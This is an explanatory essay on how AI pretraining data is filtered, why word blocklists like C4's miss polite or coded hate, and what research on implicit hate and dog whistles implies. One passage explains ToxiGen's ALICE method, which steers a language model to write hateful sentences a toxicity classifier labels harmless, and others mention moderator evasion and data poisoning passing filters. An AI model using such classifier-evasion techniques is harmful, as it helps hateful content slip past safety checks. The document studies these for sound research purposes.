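# Why word blocklists miss ideological content, and what research on coded language implies for filtering AI training data

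## How text is filtered before a language model is trained on it

A language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting which piece of text comes next, over an enormous collection of text called its *pretraining data*. Most of this text comes from the web, including news, forum threads, shop pages, patents and personal blogs. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the people who wrote it do not know that their words ended up there. Pretraining is followed by much smaller rounds of training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests.

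Developers discard most of the raw text before training starts, partly to remove writing that insults or degrades people. They commonly use two tools for this. A *blocklist* is a list of words or phrases, and developers delete any document or sentence that contains one of them. A *toxicity classifier* is a smaller model trained on labelled examples to score how likely readers are to find a text abusive. Both tools can miss a racist essay written in polite prose. They can also remove a harmless page because it contains one coarse word, or because the classifier scores its author's dialect as rude.

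Most filtering removes useless text rather than harmful text. When Raffel and colleagues wrote *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, was producing around 20 terabytes of extracted text a month. They found that most of it was gibberish or boilerplate such as menus and error messages. Cleaning the text improves the finished model. *From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026) describes ELMOD, a German-first model built at the research institute Fraunhofer IIS. The team trained several test models on 20 billion tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model trained on text their rules had rejected did worst on German test questions, and the one trained on text the rules had kept did considerably better.

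Developers filter out harmful text for different reasons. Raffel and colleagues grouped offensive language with placeholder text and source code as material unlikely to help with the tasks they cared about. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model of the same name, treats toxicity filtering as a matter of compliance, along with respecting site owners' opt-outs and removing personal data.

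The harm filter is usually one of several steps that each take little computing. For ELMOD, software first extracts the text from each web page and keeps only the German. Rules then drop junk lines, documents that do not look like prose, pages from blocked addresses and pages with too much profanity, and a last step removes duplicates. Gold and colleagues chose this order to avoid spending computing time on text that a later step would discard. These steps cut the text from 4.83 trillion words to 0.94 trillion before a learned model graded what was left.

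### The C4 corpus, step by step

The best documented blocklist in this field belongs to C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Raffel and colleagues assembled to train a model called T5. They took a single monthly snapshot of Common Crawl, from April 2019, and applied these rules:

1. Keep only lines that have at least three words and end in a full stop, an exclamation mark, a question mark or a closing quotation mark.
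2. Delete any page with fewer than five sentences.
3. Delete any page that contains a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words".
4. Delete any line with the word "Javascript", and any page with a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) or the dummy text "lorem ipsum".
5. Where the same three sentences in a row occur more than once in the corpus, keep one copy.
6. Delete any page that a language detector does not rate as English with a probability of at least 0.99.

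The filtered corpus, C4, held about 750 gigabytes of text. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, later published versions with and without the third rule, which shows the effect of the word list alone. C4 has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens without the list, and 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens with it. The list therefore removed about 8% of the documents but roughly a fifth of the tokens. The deleted pages averaged some 1,400 tokens, against about 430 for the pages that stayed. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, and the rule deletes any page that contains one.

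Shutterstock, a stock image company, originally made the list to keep embarrassing words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. In its notes to *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the company admits that the choice of words is subjective and gives the test it used: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That test is sensible for a search box, where leaving out a suggestion does almost no harm, but odd for a medical article. The list covers more than two dozen languages, including Klingon, and the company invites anyone to add entries. *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor that merges many such lists into one of over 50,000 words, describes the original as no longer maintained.

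Suppose a school clinic's web page has a menu line ("Home | About | Contact"), a line asking the visitor to enable Javascript, and five sentences: "The clinic gives free advice to teenagers. Appointments are private. Nobody needs a referral. The nurse answers questions about periods, contraception and safe sex. The phone line opens at eight." The filter removes the menu line because it has no final punctuation, and the Javascript line because it contains the word "Javascript". The remaining text passes the next rules because it has the minimum five sentences, contains no curly bracket and is in English. But "sex" is on the blocklist, so the filter removes the whole page, including the four sentences that contain no blocked word.

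Another invented page argues in five calm sentences that families of a certain religion can never be loyal citizens and that landlords should turn them away. None of its words are on the blocklist, so it stays in the corpus.

Dodge and colleagues sampled 100,000 of the documents the list had removed and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual in content. Others held pages on science, medicine, law and politics. Some of those pages may have been abusive, so the 31% is not an exact measure of how often the removals were justified, but it suggests that the list removed a great deal of ordinary text along with the pornography. They also found that the list removed African American English at a far higher rate than other English. They advise against using blocklists on web corpora at all.

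### Other kinds of filter

Some filters apply a word list sentence by sentence, deleting each sentence that contains a listed word and keeping the rest of the page. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), who surveyed 55 technical reports on language models in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested two lists this way, Shutterstock's and a refined version of Hatebase, a lexicon of hate terms. The clinic would keep four of its five sentences, but a page of abuse would also keep every sentence without a listed word. For ELMOD, Gold and colleagues use the Shutterstock list in German and English but delete a text only if more than 0.5% of its words are on the list. A 2,000-word article can contain ten such words and survive, so the rule doesn't penalize long texts as C4's does. Texts under 200 words gain nothing, because a single listed word exceeds the limit.

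A toxicity classifier gives each document a score instead of checking it against a list of words. The Apertus developers trained a separate classifier for each of nine languages, using texts labelled for five kinds of harm, namely racial and origin bias, gender and sexuality bias, religious bias, ability bias, and violence and abuse. They treated a text as toxic if it was rated above zero for any of the five. A multilingual language model, XLM-RoBERTa, turns a document into a string of numbers that represents its content, and a small neural network maps those numbers to a toxicity score. The developers set the *threshold*, the score above which a document is removed, so that the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language were deleted. Unlike a list, a classifier can take context into account, but it can recognise only the kinds of harm that the people who labelled its examples recognised.

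Developers can filter out a page by its web address, without reading the text. The simplest method checks the site's name against a list of known bad sites. Both the ELMOD pipeline and the one in *FLUX* (2026), a report on cleaning web text, use a list from Toulouse Capitole University that covers categories such as pornography, malware and phishing. The FLUX pipeline then searches the address itself for banned words in three passes. One uses a list of words that are rarely harmless, one also matches banned strings inside longer words, and one deletes the page only if two suspicious strings occur together. The site list removed 0.26% of all tokens, and the three word passes together removed less than 0.1%.

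Quality filters make up the last kind, and they usually remove far more text than any harm filter. Some are rules about form, such as those first written for DeepMind's Gopher model, which check a document's length, its share of symbols and whether it contains enough common words like "the". Others are learned from graded examples. For ELMOD, a language model graded 1.4 million documents from 0 to 5 for educational value. Gold and colleagues trained a statistical model that takes little compute to imitate the grades, and they kept documents that scored 2 or more. More than half of the corpus scored between 0 and 1. A quality filter can also remove harmful text, because a good deal of abuse is badly written. The Apertus developers relied on this when they exempted two education-filtered English datasets from toxicity filtering, reasoning that the earlier selection had been strict enough. But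 a well-organised essay with a hateful thesis could pass both kinds of quality filter. Form rules in particular are easy to satisfy. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested whether public pipelines filter out text planted to spoil training data. Poisoned documents passed the Gopher rules more often than the clean originals, in part because the planted material made short documents longer.

### Precision, recall and thresholds

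A harmless text that a filter removes is a *false positive*, and a harmful text that it lets through is a *miss*. False positives lower *precision*, the share of removed documents that are harmful, and misses lower *recall*, the share of harmful documents that the filter removes. Suppose a collection of 10,000 documents contains 200 hateful ones, and a classifier scores every document between 0 and 1. The figures below are invented, but the pattern they show is typical.

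| Threshold | Documents removed | Hateful among them | False positives | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 140 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 120 | 380 | 80 | 24% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 180 | 1,820 | 20 | 9% | 90% |

A lower threshold raises recall and lowers precision. The middle row also shows why precision tends to be poor when harm is rare. The classifier wrongly removes only 380 of 9,800 harmless documents, less than 4%, yet three out of four documents it removes are harmless.

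The Apertus quota of 5% would correspond to that middle row, with 500 documents removed. Even with a flawless ranking, precision could not exceed 40% if only 200 documents were hateful, and recall could not exceed 50% if 1,000 were. A quota fixes how much text a developer loses, so the kind of error depends on how much hateful text each language actually contains.

A blocklist has no threshold, but choosing how many words to add involves the same trade-off, because a longer list catches more of the targeted text and also deletes more harmless text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a list for removing discussion of AI systems that turn against people, with terms such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". The researchers aimed to catch all 230 documents they had labelled as such discussion while deleting less than 10% of the training data. The resulting list also caught articles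 on software, biology, ecology and military matters.

The developers' recall figure is probably too high, because they gathered their labelled documents largely from web pages containing science-fiction terms and from collections of writing on AI safety. Texts that make the same points in unusual vocabulary had little chance of entering this sample, so the filter's failures to catch them would rarely be counted. Testing a hate filter on examples found by searching for slurs overstates its recall for the same reason.

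### What developers of open corpora do now

C4 deletes a page if its text contains a single blocked word, a rule that has become uncommon among the large open corpora. *Anti-AI in the Wild* describes the filtering steps of C4, FineWeb (from the company Hugging Face) and DCLM, a corpus that came out of an academic data-selection contest. Of the three, only C4 has a blocked-word list. The FineWeb developers used C4's rules on form, along with a web address filter and the Gopher rules, but left out the word list.

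The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, describes its pipeline in unusual detail in *Olmo 3* (2025). Its corpus, Dolma 3, begins with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. To remove spam and adult sites, the developers check each page's address for banned words, using lists from FineWeb and an earlier corpus, RefinedWeb. This step deletes 2.3 billion documents, 0.9% of the pool. Rules about length delete 40%, and rules about symbols another 22%. All the filtering steps together leave 38.7 billion documents, and removing duplicates leaves 9.7 billion.

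The institute's table of removals includes neither a toxicity classifier nor a list of offensive words. The developers do search for some phrases, but for ones like "items in cart". The lack of a toxicity classifier appears to be a change, since Stranisci and Hardmeier list the institute's first Dolma corpus among those filtered with one. For Dolma 3, a classifier instead assigns every document to one of 24 topics, including adult content. The developers then set each topic's share of the final mix by training many tiny models on different mixes and comparing their results on test tasks. A hateful essay would most likely be assigned to a topic such as politics, and its chance of inclusion would rise or fall with that topic's share.

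Apertus, which uses classifiers and a quota, is the main exception among recent open models, but its filter covers only nine of the 1,811 languages in its training data.

Some filters still apply word lists to the text itself. ELMOD's ratio rule, from 2026, uses the same Shutterstock list that Raffel and colleagues used seven years earlier. Others now use the list to inspect data. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) built a search index over Apertus training data and looked up the list's entries, along with those of Weaponized Words, a multilingual lexicon of slurs, to find out how much such language the data contained. In this use, a false positive takes up some of a researcher's reading time but deletes nothing. The search still cannot find texts that contain none of the listed words.

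Much less is public about commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent technical reports tend to describe their filters in generic terms and seldom include the filtering scripts. They quote Google's report on its Gemma models, which mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" for harmful or low-quality content but doesn't specify the word lists, classifiers or thresholds.

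## What makes a text ideological, and why a word list measures something else

The invented page about disloyal families passed every rule of the C4 filter, although its author wanted landlords to turn people away because of their religion. Synonyms for its words would leave it just as harmful. *Worldview-level toxicity* is harm of this kind, which lies in the claims, assumptions and attitude of a text toward a group, whatever words the author uses. A text has it if both of these conditions hold:

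1. The author claims or takes for granted that people are inferior, dangerous or entitled to fewer rights because they belong to a certain group, for instance a race, a religion or a sex.
2. The author presents that view as correct, and is not merely reporting, analysing or opposing it.

A text can be ideological because of what it assumes as well as what it claims. Someone who writes "Now that two of those families have moved in, parents will want to walk their children to school" doesn't say that the families endanger children, but the sentence makes sense only to a reader who supposes they do. Similarly, praise for Nazism is ideological because the writer endorses its doctrine without having to state it.

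### Neighbouring concepts

Profanity is a matter of word choice and needs no target. A slur comes closer to ideology because it insults people for belonging to a group, but a dictionary editor can define a slur without insulting anyone. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026), a set of prompts for testing chatbots, uses a separate criterion for each kind of harm. A prompt is vulgar if it contains insults or profanities, racist if it contains hate, stereotyping or the demeaning of a demographic group, and radicalizing if it praises, recruits for or gives instructions for an extremist cause. A word list could check the first criterion fairly well, but checking the other two requires working out what the writer means.

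*Implicit hate* is a hateful statement that contains no slur, profanity or explicit insult. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) describes it as coded or indirect language, such as sarcasm or metaphor, that disparages a protected group or conveys prejudice against it. Much implicit hate also expresses a toxic worldview, but so does a racist tract full of slurs, which isn't implicit. Researchers usually label implicit hate in single posts, but an author can develop a worldview over twenty pages without one sentence that would look hateful on its own. *A Weakly Supervised Classifier and Dataset of White Supremacist Language* (Yoder, Diab and colleagues, 2023) reports that annotators struggle to tell from one tweet whether it expresses a far-right ideology. One earlier team gave up on single tweets and labelled users' whole histories.

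Some white supremacists also distinguish ideology from insult. Yoder and colleagues paraphrase a user of the forum Stormfront who advises others on how to get past moderators on other platforms. The user says posts about preserving the white race should be fine "as long as you don't degrade other races". A post that follows this advice can still meet both conditions, because its author usually assumes that other races are a threat.

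Misinformation is false, whatever its subject. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) uses a category called "ideological harm" that covers health disinformation and pseudoscience along with political radicalization. Its examples include warnings about vaccines and microwave ovens, which may hurt the people who believe them but are not aimed at any group. An ideological text, however, can use a correct crime statistic to argue that a whole people is criminal by nature.

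A political opinion is about what a government should do. It becomes toxic in this sense only if the author's reasons for it depend on the belief that some group is inferior, dangerous or entitled to less.

### Five hard cases

A courteous essay argues that a minority is replacing the nation. Its birth rates may be accurate, but the argument assumes that members of the minority, including citizens born in the country, can never belong to the nation. The author sincerely regards them as a threat for that reason, so the essay meets both conditions. ElSherief and colleagues print a similar tweet, which predicts that white people will soon not be a majority anywhere. Read literally, it is a demographic forecast, but an annotator wrote that it implied minorities want to take over the world.

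A history book can quote Nazi speeches without presenting them as correct. Mendu and colleagues call such text *topical*, meaning that it discusses a harm without promoting it, and they want developers to keep it. The same speech on an admirer's website would be toxic. The label can therefore depend on the surrounding text. If a developer cuts books into short pieces before filtering, a piece that contains only the speech no longer shows the historian's attitude.

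A song full of profanity usually makes no claim about any group, so it fails the first condition, but C4's word list would still remove a page of its lyrics. Lyrics that treat women as inferior could meet the first condition, but a reader has to decide whether the songwriter agrees with the character who is singing.

News reports about extremist forums, like the history book, can quote an ideology without endorsing it, but they are harder to classify because reporters often quote without comment. Two specialists with over five years' experience labelled 491 web pages for Mendu and colleagues, discussing the pages they disagreed on. The language-model judge that the team tested on these pages erred mainly on what they call reporting pages, which relay someone's hateful statement without endorsing it. An outlet can also promote a view by quoting only people who hold it, and a single article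 may not reveal this.

A sincere argument for lower immigration because a city cannot build homes fast enough is not toxic in this sense, since the reason would apply to newcomers from anywhere. ElSherief and colleagues list a superficially similar demand, "All immigration of non-whites should be ended", as an example of threats and intimidation, and its author does sort people by race. Arguments that immigrants from certain countries fit in badly lie somewhere between, and people disagree about where the line is and who should draw it. The source of a text doesn't settle whether it is toxic either. The white supremacist corpus that Yoder and colleagues collected includes an excerpt from a hate group's tweets, "keep illegal immigrants out", but plenty of ordinary voters would say the same thing, and the sentence alone doesn't meet the first condition.

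### Why a word list misses much of it

The argument against relying on blocklists for this kind of harm has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A blocklist responds only to word forms.
2. An author can state the same worldview in many forms, most of them made of ordinary words.
3. Authors who hold such views have reasons to avoid the forms on the list.
4. A blocklist therefore misses much of the text that expresses them.

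By design, a word list detects only particular words, and that isn't always a weakness. C4's rule against "lorem ipsum" works well because dummy text nearly always contains those words. Worldviews are harder to filter this way because they can be expressed in many different words. Dodge and colleagues make this point, noting that people can be hateful through innuendo.

Writers have several reasons to avoid marked words. Open insults get accounts banned, and ElSherief and colleagues add that coded language lets extremist groups deny what they meant. A polite tone probably also wins over readers whom slurs would put off. Writers who don't care about any of this will still swear and use slurs, and a list will catch many of them, but how much it misses has to be measured.

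### Hateful posts without listed words

*Latent Hatred* was an early attempt to collect coded hate deliberately. ElSherief and colleagues started with the eight largest ideological clusters of American hate groups, as classified by the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremism. They downloaded 4.7 million tweets from 2015 to 2017 from the three most-followed Twitter accounts in each cluster. They kept tweets that contained one of the 25 most distinctive words of each ideology, then discarded any that an existing classifier rated offensive or that contained a term from either of two lexicons of swearing and hate speech.

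Three crowd workers labelled each of some 19,000 remaining tweets, and a majority agreed on 95% of them. The result was 4,909 tweets of implicit hate, 933 of explicit hate and about 13,300 that were not hateful. Three trained research assistants then sorted the implicit tweets into six types: white grievance, incitement, claims of inferiority, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and threats. Before the team added examples of the rarer types, nearly two thirds of the implicit tweets were either grievance, which casts the majority as the real victims of racism, or incitement, which here includes praise for hateful movements. Writers of both types can talk mostly about their own side, so they don't need insulting words for anyone else.

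This corpus can't show how common such language is, because the team removed tweets with explicit terms. Their comparison with other hate datasets is more informative. For each dataset, they counted how many hateful posts contained a word from a list of swear words.

| Posts | How researchers chose them | Hateful posts with profanity |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Search for offensive terms | 73.9% |
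| Twitter | Search for terms from the Hatebase lexicon | 69.8% |
| Gab, a social network | Random sample | 28.2% |
| Stormfront | Sentences from the forum | 7.8% |
| Twitter (*Latent Hatred*) | Hate groups' accounts, explicit terms removed | 3.2% |

The data in the first two rows come from searches for offensive words, so they are weak evidence about hate in general. The Gab and Stormfront posts are better evidence, and most of the hateful ones contained no word from the list. Stormfront's users were writing on their own forum, out of reach of other platforms' moderators, so evasion alone doesn't explain the low figure there. Apparently people often discuss this ideology among themselves in ordinary words.

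The Stormfront figure does exaggerate what a rule like C4's would miss, since that rule deletes the whole page whenever it finds a match. About 11% of the Stormfront sentences were hateful. If 7.8% of those contain profanity, they make up about 0.9% of all sentences. In a thread of 50 sentences, with the profanity spread evenly, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.991^50, or roughly 36%, and profanity in the other sentences would raise it further. The rule would therefore often remove long threads but keep most short pages and carefully worded essays.

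In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to generate hateful and harmless sentences about 13 minority groups. For each group, they gathered 20 to 50 harmless example sentences from blogs and news, and a set of subtly hateful ones that began with posts from hate forums and Reddit. They showed the model a few examples at a time and had it write a similar one. This produced 274,186 statements, about half of them intended to be toxic. Of all the statements, 98.2% contained no word from a profanity list.

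They wrote 14,174 of the statements with a second method, called ALICE, which sets the language model against a toxicity classifier. At each step, the program scores possible next words like this:

*score = 0.5 × log P(word, from the language model) + 0.5 × log P(desired label, from the classifier)*

The first term keeps the sentence fluent and in the style of the examples. When the examples are hateful and the desired label is "harmless", the second term favours wording that the classifier labels harmless. In a small comparison, the classifier misclassified 26.4% of ALICE's sentences, against 16.8% of sentences from ordinary sampling.

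Some of that success came from making the sentences milder. When human raters checked the sentences that GPT-3 had written from hateful examples, they found 67.7% of the ordinary ones toxic but only 40.3% of those written with ALICE. The toxic half of the dataset therefore includes many statements that readers don't find hateful. Since Hartvigsen and colleagues set out to avoid slurs and profanity, the 98.2% also doesn't estimate how people write on the web. It does support the second premise, because a language model that is now six years old could produce thousands of hostile statements about 13 groups, very few of which contained a listed word.

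Both datasets are now mainly of historical interest as tests of software. The classifiers that performed poorly on them date from 2021 and 2022, and many of the Twitter accounts behind *Latent Hatred* have since been banned.

### What the C4 list let through

In April 2023 the *Washington Post* published an analysis of the websites in C4, which Meta had by then also used to train LLaMA. Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*, by two of the journalists, describes the method. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, who had recreated the corpus, extracted a list of 15.7 million domains. The reporters merged mobile and language versions of the same site and ranked sites by number of tokens. The thousand largest held only 8% of the text.

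According to Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds*, the top 200 included RT, the Russian state broadcaster formerly called Russia Today, and Breitbart, a hard-right American news site. Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns, supplied 0.00004% of the tokens, and the imageboard 4chan was also included. Stormfront ranked 27,505th. Willison (2023) found his own blog in 106,649th place with 189,767 tokens, so Stormfront, which ranked higher, must have supplied more.

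These are small amounts, and a site's name doesn't show what is on each page. RT and Breitbart also publish ordinary news, and Stormfront has a section for discussing computers, which Yoder and colleagues excluded from their corpus. Still, the Stormfront pages in C4 should contain no words from the blocklist.

Mendu and colleagues provide a broader check, based on page content instead of addresses. They used GPT-4o to label a million pages each from Common Crawl and C4 as *toxic* (promoting a harm), *topical*, or safe.

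| Kind of harm | Toxic, Common Crawl | Toxic, C4 | Topical, Common Crawl | Topical, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

The share of toxic sexual pages in C4 is less than a quarter of the share in the raw crawl, which fits a word list made up largely of sexual terms. The other two toxic shares are higher in C4, but so is the share of neutral discussion of these subjects. These increases don't mean the filter favoured hate, because C4's other rules remove shop pages and fragments, so running prose of every kind makes up more of what remains.

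A fairer comparison includes only pages on a given subject. Among pages on sexual subjects, the toxic share fell from about 80% to half. For hate and violence, it fell from around 14% to 10%. For ideological harm, it was about a quarter in both corpora, so the filter did not visibly separate pages that promote an ideology from pages that discuss one. The ideological figures are rounded, and the category includes bad health advice. The GPT-4o prompt found only 57% of the toxic ideological pages in the specialists' sample, so the true shares are probably higher.

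RT's articles have kept turning up in later training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by a research group at the Atlantic Council, found a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine at least 17 times in Common Crawl. Given the article's opening sentence, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base wrote out the rest almost word for word, so a copy almost certainly passed Meta's filters. But the audit couldn't get the same model to reproduce text from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages, so a text's presence in the crawl doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce it. The biolab story is misinformation about governments and makes no claim about the nature of a group. It shows how easily propaganda written as news can get through filters, but it is only indirect evidence about hate.

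### A blocklist of extremist vocabulary

A defender of word lists could reply that C4's list had the wrong words, and that developers could list the distinctive terms of extremist communities instead of sexual ones. The hashtag #WPWW, for "white pride world wide", and the triple brackets that antisemites put around words for Jews are rarely used outside those communities. A filter that looked for both would be very easy to run and make few mistakes. ElSherief and colleagues themselves relied on distinctive vocabulary to gather their tweets.

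Their results also show the limits of that approach. Every tweet they sent to the crowd workers came from the timeline of a hate group and contained one of the distinctive words, and about 70% were still not hateful. On the open web, where most authors belong to no such group, the share would presumably be far higher. (The team had already removed tweets with explicit terms, so the full set of matches would have looked somewhat worse for the authors and better for the list.)

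Yoder and colleagues compared a classifier with a dictionary method that other researchers had designed to find white supremacism on Twitter. The dictionary method matches posts against a list of terms, then uses a simple statistical filter to remove false positives. The classifier was trained on about 119,000 posts from white supremacist sources, with neutral and anti-racist text for contrast. Both were tested on picking out white supremacist passages among 1,798 quotations from printed propaganda and similar sources, none of which had been used to build either method.

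The dictionary method scored a random white supremacist passage above a random other passage 57% of the time, and the classifier did so 85% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The dictionary came from another medium, so a newer and larger one might do better. The classifier used only the wording, so the wording does carry a signal. But unlike a blocklist, a classifier can weigh combinations of ordinary words.

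To settle the question, researchers would need ideological text that nobody found by searching for words. *Latent Hatred* doesn't qualify, because its main sample excludes every tweet that lacked a distinctive word. Researchers could draw pages at random from an unfiltered crawl and have readers apply the two conditions without seeing any word list. They would build the list from some extremist communities and test it on others, counting the toxic pages it misses and the harmless ones it deletes, and repeat the test on pages written a year later. If the list caught most of the toxic pages each time and deleted few harmless ones, the conclusion that blocklists miss much ideological text would be wrong, at least for lists that somebody keeps up to date.

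Building such a sample takes a lot of reading because relevant pages are rare. If 0.2% of pages are toxic in the relevant way, readers would have to go through 500,000 random pages to find a thousand. Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o narrow a million random pages down to about 50,000 candidates before their specialists labelled any. The specialists' final set contains 43 pages that promote hate or violence and 50 that promote ideological harm, too few to test a list separately on each community.

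## Dog whistles: one expression, two audiences

A list of extremist terms works best when only the movement uses them, but writers can also convey a hostile message in words that everybody uses. A *dog whistle* is an expression with an ordinary meaning for most people and a second, hidden one for an in-group. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, give the example of "cosmopolitan", which most people take to mean worldly or well travelled but some antisemites use to mean Jewish. They quote a 2019 speech in which an American senator called for an end to "the cosmopolitan experiment". They count this as a dog whistle, but the sentence would read the same if the senator had meant only well-travelled people, so a speaker who is challenged can claim the ordinary meaning.

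The term "dog whistle" comes from whistles pitched too high for people to hear. *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (Saul 2018) traces its political use to Richard Morin of the *Washington Post*, who wrote about opinion polls in 1988. Pollsters had found that slightly rewording a question could change the answers a great deal, apparently because respondents heard something in it that the researchers did not. Today most people use the term for deliberate manipulation, usually by politicians.

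Coded messages are not always hateful. Saul, following the linguist Kimberly Witten, counts jokes for parents in children's cartoons as dog whistles. Mendelsohn and colleagues add that people living under censorship, and members of marginalised groups, use coded language to protect themselves. So even a perfect detector of coded speech would flag a lot of text that developers don't want to remove.

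### Slurs, euphemisms and jargon

A dog whistle leaves outsiders believing that they have understood the whole message, which distinguishes it from slurs, euphemisms and jargon. Outsiders can usually hear the insult in a slur, and listeners normally know what a euphemism such as "passed away" refers to. Jargon shuts outsiders out, but when they meet an unfamiliar abbreviation, they know that they have missed something.

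Some expressions are borderline dog whistles. White supremacists on 4chan once agreed to replace various slurs with the names of technology companies, including Google and Skype. Mendelsohn and colleagues count these as dog whistles, although a sentence that uses a company's name for a group of people will often seem odd to outsiders.

In a seminar at the Australian National University, a philosopher distinguished *sense codes*, which have an innocent meaning that outsiders know, from *nonsense codes*, which look meaningless to them. The speaker argued that only sense codes can be used to recruit new members, since nonsense codes just help insiders recognise each other. If that is right, blocklists are best at catching the codes that do the least to spread an ideology. A string like #WPWW is easy to list, but adding "cosmopolitan" would delete pages about cocktails, magazines and Greek philosophy.

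### Where the second message comes from

Linguists and philosophers disagree about how one expression can affect two audiences differently. Their answers have different consequences for a filter that uses only the text of a page.

The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready start from the *persona*, the kind of person a speaker comes across as. In *Dogwhistles, ideology and trust*, McCready (2020) distinguishes *identifying* dog whistles, which covertly signal only the speaker's persona, from *enriching* ones, which add a message that listeners can recover only if they recognise the persona. For example, everyone who hears "the cosmopolitan elite" understands a complaint about worldly people. Listeners who know how antisemites talk may also conclude that the speaker is one, and infer from this that the complaint is about Jews.

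Henderson and McCready model this with signalling games, in which a listener reasons backwards from an expression to the sort of speaker likely to have chosen it. A simplified version with invented numbers shows the idea. Suppose that 1% of speakers belong to a movement and use a certain phrase in 20% of their speeches, while everyone else uses it in 0.5%. A listener who knows these rates and hears the phrase can apply Bayes' rule:

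*P(member | phrase) = (0.01 × 0.20) / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 0.29*

This listener's estimate of the chance that the speaker is a member rises from 1% to 29%. A listener who thinks everyone uses the phrase equally often stays at 1%. Both heard the same words and differ only in what they know about the people who use them.

In their book *Signaling without Saying*, Henderson and McCready argue that dog whistles belong with social meaning, the kind of information an accent gives about a speaker, rather than with slurs or with ordinary hints, which a listener works out from the literal content of a sentence. Their earlier paper, *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology* (2019), applies a similar model to voters who keep supporting politicians known to lie, based on the idea that listeners value shared ideology as well as truth.

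On this account, much of the evidence for a second message is about the speaker. A filter that receives a paragraph without its author or site has to infer the persona from the rest of the wording. A long document with several identifying expressions may provide enough evidence, but a short one with only one usually won't.

The philosopher Saul classifies dog whistles by whether the target audience notices them and by whether the speaker intends them. With an *overt* dog whistle, the in-group knows it is getting a coded message. *Dogwhistles* (2024), a short popular introduction from Oxford University Press, calls this "overt code". In 2003 President George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness of the American people. The phrase sounded like padding to most listeners, but fundamentalist Christians use it for the power of Christ. Bush also made a point of opposing *Dred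 Scott*, the 1857 Supreme Court decision that no Black person could be a US citizen. This baffled many viewers, since hardly anyone defends that decision, but opponents of abortion understood because their own speakers often compare it with *Roe v. Wade*.

A *covert* dog whistle influences people who do not notice it. Saul's main example is an advertisement from George H. W. Bush's 1988 presidential campaign about Willie Horton, a convict who raped a woman and stabbed a man after leaving prison on temporary release. The words never mentioned race, but a photograph showed that Horton was Black. The political scientist Tali Mendelberg found that the more people saw the advertisement, the more strongly their racial resentment predicted support for Bush. The link began to weaken once the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist. Mendelberg argues that most white voters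 no longer wanted to think of themselves as racist, so the appeal stopped working when they became aware of it.

Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley found a similar effect when they added the words "inner city" to a survey question. They asked one group whether the government should spend money on prisons for "violent criminals" or on antipoverty programmes, and asked another group the same question about "violent inner city criminals". Racial attitudes predicted people's answers only when the question contained "inner city". Those with negative stereotypes of Black people then leaned towards prisons, and those with the opposite attitudes leaned away from them. Saul concludes that a covert dog whistle makes attitudes people already hold bear on a question where they otherwise would not, without conveying any particular statement.

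Speakers can also use a dog whistle without meaning to. Television producers replayed the Horton advertisement in reports about crime and negative campaigning. Saul calls such repetitions "amplifier dogwhistles" because they spread the original to far more people. Another study that Saul discusses found that even an advertisement with neutral pictures and a script about wasteful government spending increased the influence of racial resentment on voters' preferences.

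Text filters seem to have almost no chance of catching covert dog whistles. A transcript of the Horton advertisement reads as a crime story because the racial cue was in the picture. The people who label training examples for a classifier belong to the same public that fails to notice the cue, so they would not label it. And even if "government spending" can work as a dog whistle, nearly everyone who writes it is just discussing budgets.

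Khoo (2017), in *Code words in political discourse*, goes further and argues that code words have no second meaning. One of the paper's two initial tests is whether a speaker can affirm one meaning of a word while denying the other. "Funny" passes, because "Smith is a funny man who is not humorous" makes sense when "funny" means strange. If "inner city" could also mean "poor and African American", a speaker could likewise describe someone as an inner city pastor who comes from, lives in and works in the suburbs. That sounds like a contradiction, so the phrase seems to have only its geographical meaning.

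The philosopher Jason Stanley has a subtler proposal, in which "inner city" or "welfare" carries a racial claim in the background, as "John stopped smoking" carries the claim that John used to smoke. A speaker cannot deny such a background claim without contradiction, so "John stopped smoking. He never smoked at all" makes no sense. But Khoo points out that a speaker can say without contradiction that food stamps help many inner city families, most of whom are white, even if the sentence is false.

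The effect comes instead from an inference that listeners make for themselves:

1. The speaker says that a programme will mainly benefit inner city Americans.
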